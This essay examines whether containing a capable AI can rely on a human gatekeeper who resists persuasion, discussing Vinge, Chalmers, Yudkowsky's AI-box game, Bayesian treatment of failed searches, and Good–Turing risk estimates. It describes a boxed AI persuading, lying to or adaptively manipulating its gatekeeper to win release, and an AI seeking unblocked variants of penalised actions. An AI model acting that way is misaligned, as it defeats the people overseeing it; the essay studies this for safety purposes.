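# Can containment of a capable AI rest on a human gatekeeper who resists persuasion?

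## What a boxed AI and its gatekeeper are

Boxing an AI means confining it so that it can affect the world only through a restricted channel, usually one that carries nothing but text. The machine has no network connection and controls no equipment. The gatekeeper is the person who talks with the AI through this channel and can release it, for instance by connecting it to the internet.

Boxing appeals to people because they would not have to trust the AI. If the box holds, even an AI with hostile aims does no harm, and its builders can use its answers while they learn what they have built. LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference entry on a web forum about reasoning and AI, divides the problem into stopping the AI from interacting with the world and stopping it from convincing its builders to let it out. Computer security deals with the first part, but the second depends on a person,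 and better hardware does not help with it.

### Why the channel stays open

An AI is useful to its builders only if it gives them information, such as a proof, a drug design or a forecast. In a 2010 article, the philosopher David Chalmers applied this point to an ideal he called the "leakproof singularity", in which researchers would run AI systems inside a simulated world that nothing could leave, and study them before deciding whether to give them access to ours. He concluded that a truly leakproof version is impossible, or at least pointless, because researchers who learn anything from the simulation have let something out of it. In *The Singularity*, his later reply to commentators on the article, he held that the greatest danger of leakage comes from simulations that somebody observes.

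Computer security has an older version of the problem, Butler Lampson's "confinement problem" of 1973, which concerned programs that leak their users' data. Chalmers credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with drawing attention to it. A data leak does harm by reaching the wrong person, whereas the worry in boxing is what the gatekeeper, the intended recipient, does after reading the AI's message.

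Builders can choose how much information the channel carries. An AI restricted to ten yes-or-no answers can produce only 2^10, or 1,024, different sets of replies, few enough for someone to consider each one before the session begins. A page of free prose has more possible versions than anyone could read. Restricting the AI to ten such answers also makes it much less useful than letting it write a page.

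Chalmers also advised researchers to keep knowledge about human beings from leaking into the box, since an AI could use it to work out how its observers would react. Developers now do the opposite when they train language models on vast amounts of human writing.

### Why people came to doubt the gatekeeper

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines physically, or build rules into them, and then examine their results and use them safely. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He called confinement "intrinsically impractical" and offered a thought experiment in which you are locked in your house with only limited data access to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He argued that, over what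 you would experience as years, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Ten years for you would be a little over five minutes for them.

The prisoner in this story has a human-level mind that runs faster, which Vinge called "weakly superhuman". He kept "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ in kind. His case against the box therefore doesn't depend on a mysterious genius, which is its main strength. But the extra speed only gives the prisoner more time to think between messages. Its masters read at their own pace, so it sends them no more text than a slower prisoner would. Vinge wrote that there was "little doubt" that a few centuries of thought would produce the right message for a particular reader, but he gave no further argument. He also asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human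 insight. If it would not, extra time may not let a human-level mind achieve everything it wants either.

Vinge separately objected to Drexler's built-in rules. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly inferior to unrestricted ones, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous models. The same competitive pressure applies to proposals for a very narrow channel.

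Nine years later, the dispute took the form most people now know. Yudkowsky (2002), in *AI-Box Experiments*, a mailing list post of 6 July 2002, presented it as a dialogue between two unnamed speakers. Eliezer Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The first speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single communications channel to the original programmers, so that the AI cannot get out until they are convinced that it is safe. The second replies that this might work for an AI dumber than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human ability, would simply convince them to open the box: "Humans are not secure." The first speaker cannot see how talk alone could make people do something they do not want to do. The second answers that the AI would make them want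 to do it. The first insists that one can always say no, whatever the AI's message. The second proposes a test in which the gatekeeper receives ten dollars if the attempt at persuasion fails.

That trial is the AI-box game, a role-played test over text chat in which one person plays the boxed AI and another plays the gatekeeper. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to a release before time runs out. Yudkowsky had played the game twice when he wrote his web page of suggested rules. He opened the page with the same dialogue and described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

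The supporter of the box in the dialogue plans to release the AI once the programmers believe it is safe. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, a message sent the next day, Yudkowsky (2002) paraphrased the people he was answering as planning to hold the AI "until it convinces us that it's Friendly", his word for having benevolent goals. The gatekeeper in that plan has to be open to persuasion, and must accept a sound case for release and reject an unsound one, when either may come from an AI that argues better than the gatekeeper does.

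A gatekeeper may instead intend never to release the AI. Chalmers attributes to Yampolskiy the view that nobody should release a boxed AI, even with reason to think it benign. Chalmers is not sure he agrees, because someone will probably build an unconfined system sooner or later, and he thinks it is better if the first one is benign.

In a second message on 7 July, Yudkowsky addressed people who wanted a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory around the machine. He called all such proposals "moot" if one could clearly demonstrate that the humans cannot keep the AI in. His conclusion depends heavily on that condition, but the conditional claim is right, because a sealed laboratory won't contain the AI if the person who controls the door can be persuaded to open it.

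In 2010, Chalmers used "AI+" for systems above human level and "AI++" for systems as far beyond the cleverest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. He thought an AI++ that communicated with people would get out if it wanted to, because it could understand human psychology well enough to work out what would persuade them. He was more hopeful about the earlier, weaker systems, and thought researchers who avoided communicating with them might at least get a period of safe observation. They could then allow limited communication and, later, wider access.

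All three writers make the danger depend on how capable the AI is, but they emphasize different capabilities. Vinge emphasizes time to think, Yudkowsky's critic supposes a mind both faster and better than ours, and Chalmers supposes a detailed model of the people outside. They were confident that a capable enough AI would find words that would persuade its gatekeeper, but they had no measurements and were judging a mind nobody had met. The speaker who cannot imagine what those words would be, and is confident of the opposite, was also judging such a mind.

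### Persuasion and the other ways out

Vinge's prisoner goes free as a side effect of advice that the masters follow for some purpose of their own. They never decide to release anyone. (Advice might also do harm while the AI stays in its box, which is a separate problem.) Persuasion, which is narrower, means getting someone to choose an action knowingly and voluntarily, by communication alone. A persuaded gatekeeper understands that the next keystroke will release the AI and presses the key because they have come to want that.

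Yudkowsky drew much the same line in his rules. If a gatekeeper types the words of release in reply to some other question, the AI player has used trickery and has not won. The AI player also doesn't win if the gatekeeper accepts a technical gift that a real AI could obviously use to escape, because the gatekeeper has still not decided to release it. The rules also exclude real-world payments and hired gangs. He granted that these were "creative solutions" but said the game was not testing them. He also set aside the night janitor with a cellphone, whom a real AI might persuade to help it if security were lax. The janitor has the physical means to release the AI but not the authority, and the question concerns the person who has both. It also excludes purely technical escapes through hardware or software flaws, because they involve no human decision.

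Promises and lies complicate these distinctions. A boxed AI has no money to hand over, so any bribe it offers is a promise about what it would do once free. Yudkowsky let the AI player promise anything within the fiction but nothing outside it. He also permitted lies, because a real gatekeeper could not tell an honest AI from one pretending to be honest. "Knowingly" therefore means that the gatekeeper knows they are choosing to release the AI, even if they do so because they believe a lie. Verbal threats are harder to classify, because a gatekeeper who gives in to one acts knowingly but hardly voluntarily, and the rules clearly exclude only real-world force.

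A real AI would have no reason to limit itself to persuasion if something else worked better. Evidence about persuasion can therefore show that containment fails, but not that it works. If a gatekeeper is persuaded, containment has failed however good the hardware is, but a gatekeeper who resists closes only one escape route.

### Three questions that people run together

The supporter of the box claims that there is no chance of the AI persuading the gatekeeper, that a person can always say no, and that no one can imagine a message that would work. These claims raise at least three separate questions, and evidence on one may not bear on the others.

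The existence claim is that at least one message the channel could carry would lead a particular gatekeeper to release the AI. It leaves open whether any human or machine could ever find that message.

The reliability claim is that gatekeepers will refuse often enough for containment to depend on them. It concerns the fraction of actual conversations, with a persuader of a given ability, that end in release. How low that fraction must be depends on the number of conversations and on how much damage a single release would do.

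A gatekeeper might be persuadable in principle and still dependable in practice. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, yet people trust such locks because a thief is unlikely to guess it. The comparison makes gatekeepers look a little too dependable, though, because a thief learns almost nothing from trying a wrong combination on a good lock, while an AI can learn from a gatekeeper's replies.

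One voluntary release shows that some message can persuade that gatekeeper, but it is little evidence of how often others would release the AI. A long run of refusals is evidence of how often persuaders of that strength succeed, though it can't rule out that an untried message would work. Yudkowsky named two "very strong" claims as the ones in dispute, and neither is only about whether a persuasive message exists. The first is that a transhuman AI can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, which implies that the AI would also find such a message. The second is "I can't imagine how even a real transhuman AI could persuade me", said by someone whose mind is made up. Taken literally, this second claim is only about what the speaker can imagine, so it could be true of someone who would soon open the box.

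People need evidence that a safety measure works before they rely on it, and that evidence is hard to get for a gatekeeper. Nobody can list the messages that would persuade a given person to release the AI, and the person's own prediction can't settle the matter because its reliability is in question. A trial against a weaker persuader doesn't show whether the gatekeeper would resist a stronger one. A trial against the boxed AI itself, with a working release switch, could end with the AI being released. The builders could disconnect the switch first, but a gatekeeper who knows this has less reason to refuse, and one who doesn't know is being deceived by the people whose judgement the arrangement depends on.

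## Does failing to imagine a persuasive argument show there is none?

The supporter of the box in Yudkowsky's dialogue cannot imagine anything that even a transhuman AI could say to change their mind, and offers this as a reason to trust them with the door. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. I have tried to imagine a message that would make me release the AI, and I have found none.
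2. If such a message existed, I would have found it.
3. Therefore no such message exists.

People who argue this way usually don't state the second premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The conclusion is that there is no argument that would persuade one particular gatekeeper, the speaker.

Yudkowsky replied in 2008, in an essay about problems that look impossible. When someone can't think of an argument that would convince them, he wrote, it "just means" that their brain is running a search that "hasn't yet turned up a path". His reply also has two premises:

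1. A person who cannot imagine a persuasive message has searched their own mind and found none.
2. A search can miss something that exists.
3. Therefore the person's failure does not prove that no such message exists.

This is sound, but it doesn't show that a persuasive message exists, although the word "yet" suggests that a longer search would find one. It also leaves open whether a failed search should make us think such a message is less likely. It should, although the word "just" suggests otherwise.

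Yudkowsky had a more general reason for distrusting the search. He wrote that when people call something impossible, they often mean only that they see no way to do it, and that it may look less impossible after a year or five of study. Readers of an internet forum were baffled to hear that gatekeepers had released him in the AI-box game, and one wondered whether the tests were fakes. But Yudkowsky wrote that the game had never seemed impossible to him, so what someone can imagine depends on the person as well as the problem.

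### When an argument from ignorance works

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has evidence for it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy, with examples such as "ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't". The philosopher Douglas Walton defended it in *Arguments from Ignorance* as a common and legitimate type of argument.

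In *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, Christopher Stephens (2011) sets out Walton's analysis of good arguments from absent evidence. The speaker has no evidence for a claim, but would have some if the claim were true, and so concludes that the claim is false. In one of Stephens's examples, a bear that came by a cabin in the snow would have left tracks. There are no tracks, so no bear has come by.

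The supporter's argument has the same form, so calling it an argument from ignorance is not enough to dismiss it. Its strength depends on whether the second premise holds as well for a person imagining messages as for a person looking at fresh snow. In Walton's bad cases, the speaker would have no evidence even if the claim were true. Some persuasive messages would put a gatekeeper in that position. If a message would work because of a weakness the gatekeeper has never noticed in themselves, they will find nothing by searching, just as they would if they had no such weakness.

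Some philosophers doubt that whether an argument from ignorance is good depends only on what the speaker would know. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* argues that certain arguments from ignorance are good even where the truth could have stayed hidden. The presumption of innocence may be a familiar example. A court acquits when it finds no proof of guilt, although guilty people often leave none, because it would rather free a guilty person than punish an innocent one. Hinton (2018), in *On Arguments from Ignorance*, also gives the argument a presumptive form, in which the conclusion stands until someone rebuts it.

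For AI containment, it is safer to presume that a persuasive message exists than to apply this idea and presume that none does until someone produces one. If the second presumption is wrong, the AI itself will probably disprove it during the conversation, and the gatekeeper will release an AI that the builders thought too dangerous to release.

### What a failed search does to the odds

Most real searches succeed only some of the time, so neither of Walton's conditionals is quite true of them. Stephens therefore replaces the conditionals with probabilities and uses Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability after an observation.

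Let p be the probability, before any search, that some message would persuade this gatekeeper. Let d be the search power, the chance that the search would have found a persuasive message if there was one. Assume too that the searcher never mistakes a useless message for a persuasive one. If the search fails, either a message exists and the search missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there was nothing to find, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd. The probability that a message exists, given that the search failed, is therefore:

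p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose the probability p that a persuasive argument exists is 0.5 before anyone tries to imagine one. If the chance d of thinking of such an argument, given that one exists, is 0.1, then failing to think of one lowers the probability only to 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47. If d is 0.9, the same failure lowers it to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

| Probability before the search | After a failure, d = 0.1 | After a failure, d = 0.5 | After a failure, d = 0.9 |
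|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

The supporter's conclusion follows only if d is 1, because a failed search then lowers p to zero. Yudkowsky's "just means" is strictly right only if a failed search leaves p unchanged, which requires d to be 0. For any value in between, failing to imagine a persuasive message is some evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky himself has defended this general rule about missing evidence, so the charitable reading of his 2008 remark is that he thought d was very small.

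The calculation is simpler in odds, because a failed search multiplies the odds that a message exists by 1 − d. A search would need a power of about 0.99 to lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.01. Ten independent searches with a power of 0.1 each would lower it from 0.5 to about 0.26. But a person who searches their own mind ten times mostly repeats the same search, so they gain much less.

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of science whom Stephens cites, examined the same kind of reasoning in 2009. He asked whether, if finding a fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor, failing to find one is evidence that they don't, and how strong that evidence is. He used the "law of likelihood", under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. For a gatekeeper's failed search,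 that ratio is 1 − d to 1. It does not depend on p, so two people who disagree about whether persuasive messages exist can still agree on how strong the evidence from a failed search is, provided they agree about d. A gap in the fossil record is weak evidence because few animals leave fossils, and a failed search is weak evidence for the same reason if it never had much chance of success.

Stephens adds that the searcher must actually look. A company that has never looked for a drug's side effects does not have even slight evidence that the drug is free of them. The searcher must also take account of everything else they know. In his cabin example, if the owner has a friend staying who likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely whether or not a bear came by, so it is not evidence either way. A gatekeeper who has reason to think people misjudge what would sway them must likewise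 allow for that.

Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects to the view that an absence counts as evidence only when people strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the Earth's deep past appeal to absences even though they usually don't expect to find much. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. By the same reasoning, a gatekeeper's failure to imagine a persuasive message is a good reason to study how well people predict their own reactions, but it wouldn't yet justify relying on gatekeepers.

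### Why a gatekeeper's search is weak

Nobody has measured d for a gatekeeper who tries to imagine what an AI might write. There are several reasons to think it is small.

Many people barely search. Yudkowsky was fairly sure that people who call a hard problem impossible haven't spent even five minutes by the clock on it. He noticed that people who tried to guess how he had won his games tended to suggest methods that fairly obviously wouldn't work. He thought they were seizing on any solution to escape the discomfort of the puzzle. A gatekeeper who hopes to find nothing has an even stronger motive to stop early.

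Even an honest and patient search covers only the messages that the gatekeeper can think of. A persuasive message might rest on a proof that the gatekeeper could not devise, or on facts they don't know. Similarly, a chess beginner who studies a position and sees no danger has learned very little about what a grandmaster would do with it. To reliably find a transhuman persuader's messages, a gatekeeper would have to be about as good at finding them as the persuader is. If the persuader is no abler than the gatekeeper, the messages to worry about are ones that someone like the gatekeeper could find, so failing to think of any is better evidence that there are none.

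Even a gatekeeper who thinks of the right words must also recognise that they would work. Gatekeepers make this judgement calmly and in advance, about a future self who will have spent hours talking with the AI and may believe different things by the end. They also tend to judge a description of an argument instead of the argument itself. Anyone can imagine "a proof that the AI is safe" without being able to imagine the proof, and the description alone persuades nobody. Because a persuader can adapt to each reply, a thorough search for persuasive arguments would have to cover whole conversations, including the gatekeeper's own replies.

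Search power can be high for some messages and nil for others. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that an ordinary message, such as a plea or promise the gatekeeper can easily picture, would persuade them, a 0.25 chance that only a message aimed at an unnoticed weakness would, and a 0.5 chance that nothing would. If a persuasive ordinary message exists, the gatekeeper's search finds it nine times in ten, but the search never finds the other kind. After a failed search, the chance that an ordinary message would work falls to about 0.03, while the chance that only the other kind would work rises from 0.25 to about 0.32. The gatekeeper can reasonably stop worrying about pleas and promises, but nearly all the remaining danger comes from messages they can't think of. A list of known tricks has a similar limitation. Yudkowsky, who refused to say how he had won, advised readers to "respect the unknown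 unknowns".

Asking many confident people doesn't help much, because of a selection effect. Someone who thought of a message that would persuade them would probably stop saying that nothing could. The people who still say it are those who looked for such a message and didn't find one, and there would be plenty of them whether or not persuasive messages exist. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people in this group who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how a transhuman AI would persuade them. By his account, the gatekeeper in his second game had said just that, and then released the AI. One game with twenty dollars at stake can't establish the value of d, but it suggests that people who sincerely can't imagine a persuasive message may still release the AI later.

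### Possible does not mean probable

A weak search barely changes p, the probability that a persuasive argument exists, but p may already have been low. If a gatekeeper has good independent reasons to put p at 0.1, and their search had a 0.1 chance of finding such an argument if there was one, then finding none lowers p only to 0.09. Their confidence that no such argument exists comes almost entirely from those other reasons.

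If a gatekeeper plans to release the AI once it convinces them that it is safe, p must be close to 1. So only people who plan never to release the AI, or at least never because of what it tells them, can argue from failure of imagination.

For those people, p is much harder to estimate. The number of possible messages is enormous, and people do abandon convictions they once thought permanent. But no law guarantees that every mind can be persuaded by some message. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay pointed out that nobody could win the game against a rock resting on the button for refusal. A human gatekeeper is different from a rock, and builders who wanted a gatekeeper that always refused wouldn't need the conversation. Still, the example shows that whether a message would persuade someone depends on that particular mind, and that even a very clever persuader isn't guaranteed to have a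 message that works.

Even if a persuasive message exists, the AI still has to find it. For the gatekeeper whose failed search leaves a 0.47 probability that such a message exists, the chance of a release is about 0.43 if the AI would find an existing message nine times in ten, but about 0.005 if it would find one only once in a hundred times. The gatekeeper is close to useless in the first case and might be worth having in the second, though a persuasive message is equally likely to exist in both. Yudkowsky's reply removes a bad reason for trusting the gatekeeper, but it doesn't provide the probability that a persuasive message exists or the probability that the AI would find it. Critics of boxing can also make the supporter's mistake in reverse, by concluding that no gatekeeper could hold out because they can't imagine how one would.

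### A claim that no refusal can refute

Computer security research raises a further objection to the claim that a persuasive message must exist. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that a failure can show a system was insecure, but no observation can prove a system secure, because the failure may not have happened yet. So nobody can refute a prediction of failure that sets no time limit. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, reports that he used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute a prediction that an attacker will eventually guess it.

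The claim that some message would persuade a given gatekeeper is at least as hard to refute. If the gatekeeper refuses for two hours, or for two years, a critic can answer that the AI had not found the message yet, or that a better AI would have. Herley follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating this as a flaw in a claim. In practice, a newly imagined attack can always justify another safeguard, and since no observation can justify removing one, safeguards pile up and nobody has a systematic way to rank them.

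Herley also distinguishes what can happen from what will. Some security writers call a system insecure if a bad outcome is possible at all. He treats this as a definition because no observation could refute it as a claim, and he adds that few people would dispute that some things that can happen do not. The same distinction separates the existence claim, which is about what can happen, from the reliability claim, which is about what will.

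His criticism is fair, but a claim that no observation can refute may still become less probable. Each failed search multiplies the odds that a persuasive argument exists by 1 − d. A long series of strong and varied attempts could therefore make its existence very unlikely, although only a search that was certain to find such an argument if it existed could reduce the probability to zero.

Herley observes that a successful attack exposes a mistaken assumption about what an attacker cannot do. The assumption that no AI can persuade the gatekeeper could be disproved in the same way, but that is little comfort to anyone relying on the gatekeeper, because the AI might be released in the process.

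Both sides could argue more usefully if they named the persuader, the time allowed and the number of conversations. For example, fifty refusals would refute the claim that a particular persuader will obtain at least one release in fifty two-hour conversations. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that researchers improve security claims by looking for counterexamples, as Popper thought scientists should improve their theories. It compares finding software bugs to fishing with a net. The comparison also suits trials with a weak persuader, which could miss a persuasive argument however often they are repeated, just as a wide-mesh net misses small fish.

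### Messages too short to persuade

Extra intelligence must stop helping if the channel is narrow enough. In a later online discussion, Yudkowsky proposed a harder version of the game, in which the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment and has told friends that they will do it immediately. The AI player can count on delivering only one prepared message, at most a sentence long. Yudkowsky thought he would still have a decent chance of winning against someone who believed in boxing, if the stakes were large enough to make him play again. A reader replied that a chat message, limited to about the length of four tweets, might be too short for superintelligence to help enough. Some length must be too short, the reader argued, because even the most convincing single-character message would hardly persuade anyone.

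The reader was right that there is a threshold, and the supporter's inference also works best for very short messages. A gatekeeper can consider every character on a keyboard in a few minutes, so d is close to 1 and Walton's conditional is nearly true. Much the same holds for the 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. But the number of possible messages grows quickly with length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 206 trillion ten-character strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but reading them at one a second would take about six and a half million years.

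Even a short message can have a large effect, because it can draw on what the reader already believes. The word "fire" can empty a building. A single "yes" can decide a great deal if the gatekeeper has asked an important question, so builders who want to keep the AI's influence small would have to restrict the questions as well as the answers.

A channel that can carry a page can also carry a sentence, so raising the limit never removes a message, and the chance that a persuasive message exists never falls. This doesn't show where the threshold is. Yudkowsky thought a sentence might be enough for him, while the reader suspected it might be too little for a superintelligence, but neither had measured anything. Only experiments can show how much persuasion weakens when messages are shorter or slower.

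## Does blocking a known trick make a gatekeeper safe?

People who hear that a gatekeeper has released the AI in a test tend to ask what the trick was. If they hear a guess, they conclude that they would not have fallen for it, or at least won't now. They are relying on the single-trick assumption, the belief that a persuader depends on one technique, so knowing that technique is enough to stop it.

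A gatekeeper who knows about a particular trick may well be able to resist it, just as someone who knows how a card trick works is hard to fool with it. But a capable AI probably knows other tricks that the gatekeeper doesn't.

### Why Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret

Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box game forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree. He explained in the rules that if the gatekeeper lets the AI out, "naysayers" can't reply that what the AI said wouldn't have convinced them. As long as they don't know what happened, they "can't argue themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". Secrecy also meant that neither player had to worry about looking foolish or dishonest in public.

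A good argument supports this policy. A transcript records what persuaded one person. A reader who says "that wouldn't have worked on me" may be correct, but a persuader talking to that reader would have said something else. The reader also reads the transcript calmly, already knows how the conversation ends, and never has to reply.

Yudkowsky later gave one hint about his method, saying there was "no super-clever special trick to it" and that he "just did it the hard way". If so, future gatekeepers have no single clever move to learn about and block. But nobody outside the games can check his account, and "the hard way" could mean many different approaches or one approach pursued with great effort.

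### How much risk one trick carries

Suppose an AI can try fifty independent approaches on a gatekeeper, and each has a 2% chance of success. Each approach fails with probability 0.98, so the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.98^50 = 63.6%

Suppose an AI can try fifty tricks, each with an independent 2% chance of persuading the gatekeeper. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^50, or 63.6%. If the gatekeeper learns to resist one trick perfectly, the chance falls only to 1 − 0.98^49, or 62.8%. The gatekeeper would have to block forty-eight of the fifty to bring it below 5%.

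The result is very different if a single approach carries all the risk. Blocking that approach removes the risk entirely.

| How the risk is spread | Chance of release before blocking | Chance after blocking the most effective approach |
|---|---|---|
| One approach carries all of it | 63.6% | 0% |
| One approach at 40%, forty-nine at about 1% each | 63.6% | 39.3% |
| Fifty approaches at 2% each | 63.6% | 62.8% |

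The single-trick assumption is therefore a claim about how risk is distributed, and it needs evidence. Knowing that a gatekeeper gave in doesn't provide any, because a release is equally likely in every row of the table.

We could learn more from two releases if we knew how each came about. Suppose the AI tries its approaches in random order and stops when one succeeds. The chance that the second gatekeeper gives in to the same approach as the first is one in fifty if fifty approaches share the risk equally, and 100% if one approach carries all the risk. Seeing the same approach work twice would therefore multiply the odds of the single-trick assumption over the equal-risk one by fifty. But a persuader who repeated what had worked before would produce the same pattern, so observers would also need to know how the persuader chose.

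The 63.6% figure assumes that the approaches are independent. If the same 2% of gatekeepers give in to every approach and the rest never give in, the total risk from fifty approaches is 2%. If each approach works on a different 2% of gatekeepers, the total risk is 100%. Blocking one approach achieves little in either case, because it can lower the total risk by at most that approach's own chance of success, which is 2 percentage points.

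### Tricks that nobody can list

To block every trick, a gatekeeper would first have to list them all. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable to us in some domain when we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or predict precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice within the game, although the novice knows it won't knock over the board. Superior intelligence is the classic cause, but Yudkowsky thought a less competent agent could also surprise us if it searched among options that people handle badly. An AI with unimpressive overall abilities might therefore still use unfamiliar tricks.

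He called the uncontainability "strong" when an agent uses facts we don't know, so we wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if we saw it in advance. Someone in the eleventh century could understand cooling a house with river water. But they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the facts that explain why it works.

This comparison only partly fits persuasion. An air conditioner cools a room even if its owner doesn't understand it, but a message persuades only through how its reader interprets it. The gatekeeper will probably understand the message, or think they do, but may not understand why it would change their mind. They would need to know that to list the trick beforehand.

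A persuader can also respond to the list. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes another of Yudkowsky's concepts: if programmers penalise the action an AI judges best, it may next choose the most similar action that escapes the penalty. In the entry's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, so it considers inventing a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it thinks of building another machine to do so, then of paying people to do it, and later of running an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

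*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains why actions similar to a blocked one are attractive to an AI. The AI probably favoured the forbidden behaviour because it scored highly on the AI's goal. A very similar behaviour is likely to score nearly as well, and may be just as dangerous.

Arbital's entry is about rules that programmers write into an AI, whereas a gatekeeper's knowledge of a trick is an obstacle outside the AI. But the conditions for the problem can hold in both cases. The AI must be searching for any way to achieve its goal, and there must be too many possible actions for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant ones. An AI that is trying to get released and can write free-form text meets both conditions.

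In the fifty-approach example, if the blocked approach has a close variant that works equally well, the AI can use that instead, and the risk returns to 63.6%. Even if all the risk comes from one approach, that approach may have many variants, and a gatekeeper who has learned to recognise one hasn't blocked the rest. The number of tricks depends partly on how broadly we define a trick.

### Defences that their own designer cannot break

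Cryptographers have long dealt with people who assume a system is safe because they can't find an attack on it themselves. Schneier (1998) wrote in *Crypto-Gram*, his computer security newsletter, that anyone, from a clueless amateur to the best cryptographer, can create an algorithm that he himself can't break. The hard part is creating one that nobody else can break after years of analysis. In a later post, *Schneier's Law*, he extended the remark to all kinds of security systems, explaining that people build something they can't break and then use that as evidence that it is unbreakable.

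A gatekeeper who prepares an answer to every trick they know can't think of a way past their own defence. As the previous section showed, that may be only weak evidence that no way exists.

Schneier also told the story of an amateur who kept bringing his cipher to a cryptographer. Each time the cryptographer broke it, the amateur changed it to block that attack. After a few rounds, the cryptographer laid three envelopes on a table and said that each contained an attack on the latest version. The amateur could read one, but was not to come back until he had found the other two, and he never returned.

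Schneier (1999), in *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, used the analogy of an engineer whose bridges keep collapsing. The first stands for a day, the second for three days, and the third for two weeks until a rainstorm brings it down. A fourth has stood for a month and survived two rainstorms, and Schneier asked whether anyone should believe that it is safe. A gatekeeper who has given in to several tricks and learned to resist each one is much like the fourth bridge.

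He acknowledged that people, even amateurs, occasionally design strong ciphers, so his remark doesn't imply that every defence fails. His own team spent more than a thousand hours analysing Twofish, their own cipher, and breaking simplified versions of it. People come to trust a cipher after capable outsiders have tried hard to break it and failed. Testing a gatekeeper this way would require outsiders at least as persuasive as the boxed AI, and if the AI argues better than any person, only another AI could take that role.

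### Estimating the tricks that nobody has seen

Testers who can't list the unknown tricks may still be able to estimate how often they will meet one. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for this kind of problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Good–Turing estimation uses the number of kinds seen exactly once to infer the chance that the next observation will be of an unseen kind. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, proposed using it to estimate the risk that remains after a program has passed its tests. If f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n observations, the estimated chance that the next one will be new is:

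f₁ / n

To see why, suppose we set aside one observation. Its kind will be missing from the others only if that kind occurred once. If we repeat this for every observation, f₁ of the n will look new. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) confirms that leaving out one observation at a time gives the Good–Turing formula.

Suppose builders hold 200 test conversations and 40 end in release. Observers sort these releases into 15 approaches, 8 of which succeeded only once. An estimated 4% of further conversations (8/200) would end in release through an approach that had not succeeded before. A gatekeeper who had learned to resist all 15 known approaches would still face that risk in each conversation. Over 20 conversations, the chance of at least one release would be about 56%.

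Builders can use this estimate to check the single-trick assumption. If all forty releases had come from the same approach, no approach would have succeeded exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. If many approaches had each succeeded once, that would suggest the risk is widely spread. A few games are not enough for this check, because after a single game that ended in release, the formula gives 1/1, or 100%.

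The formula also gives zero if every gatekeeper refuses, which is too reassuring. Böhme instead counts every kind of behaviour, harmless or not. Suppose 100 conversations each feature one approach and all end in refusal, but 30 of the approaches appear only once. The chance that the next conversation will bring something new is then about 30%. A release would be something new, even through a familiar approach, so 30% is also an estimated upper limit on the chance of a release. That is a weak assurance, but the 100 refusals do not justify a much stronger one without further assumptions.

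*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for deciding when to stop testing an AI. Developers can check the upper bound on the chance of a new failure after every test and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the statistical guarantee. They can also count a failure as new only if their existing fixes would not have dealt with it, so the bound can measure the risk that remains after known tricks are blocked. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of meeting a new failure never rises as testing continues and approaches zero.

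Under their assumptions, blocking one trick after another does eventually work. But they assume that tasks after release follow a fixed distribution, and that the test tasks either come from that distribution or differ from it in a known way.

### Why the estimate fails against a persuader who adapts

In the 200 test conversations, new approaches may have caused only 4% of outcomes because the testers mostly used familiar ones. An AI that wants to be released can use an unfamiliar approach every time once it notices the gatekeeper resisting familiar ones. If that approach succeeds half the time, the same gatekeeper has a 50% risk of failing in each conversation, even if 4% was an accurate estimate for the testers' mix of approaches.

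In *Security in the Real World*, Schneier (1999) distinguished safety engineers, who deal with random faults, from security engineers, who face an adversary who will repeatedly make "exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time".

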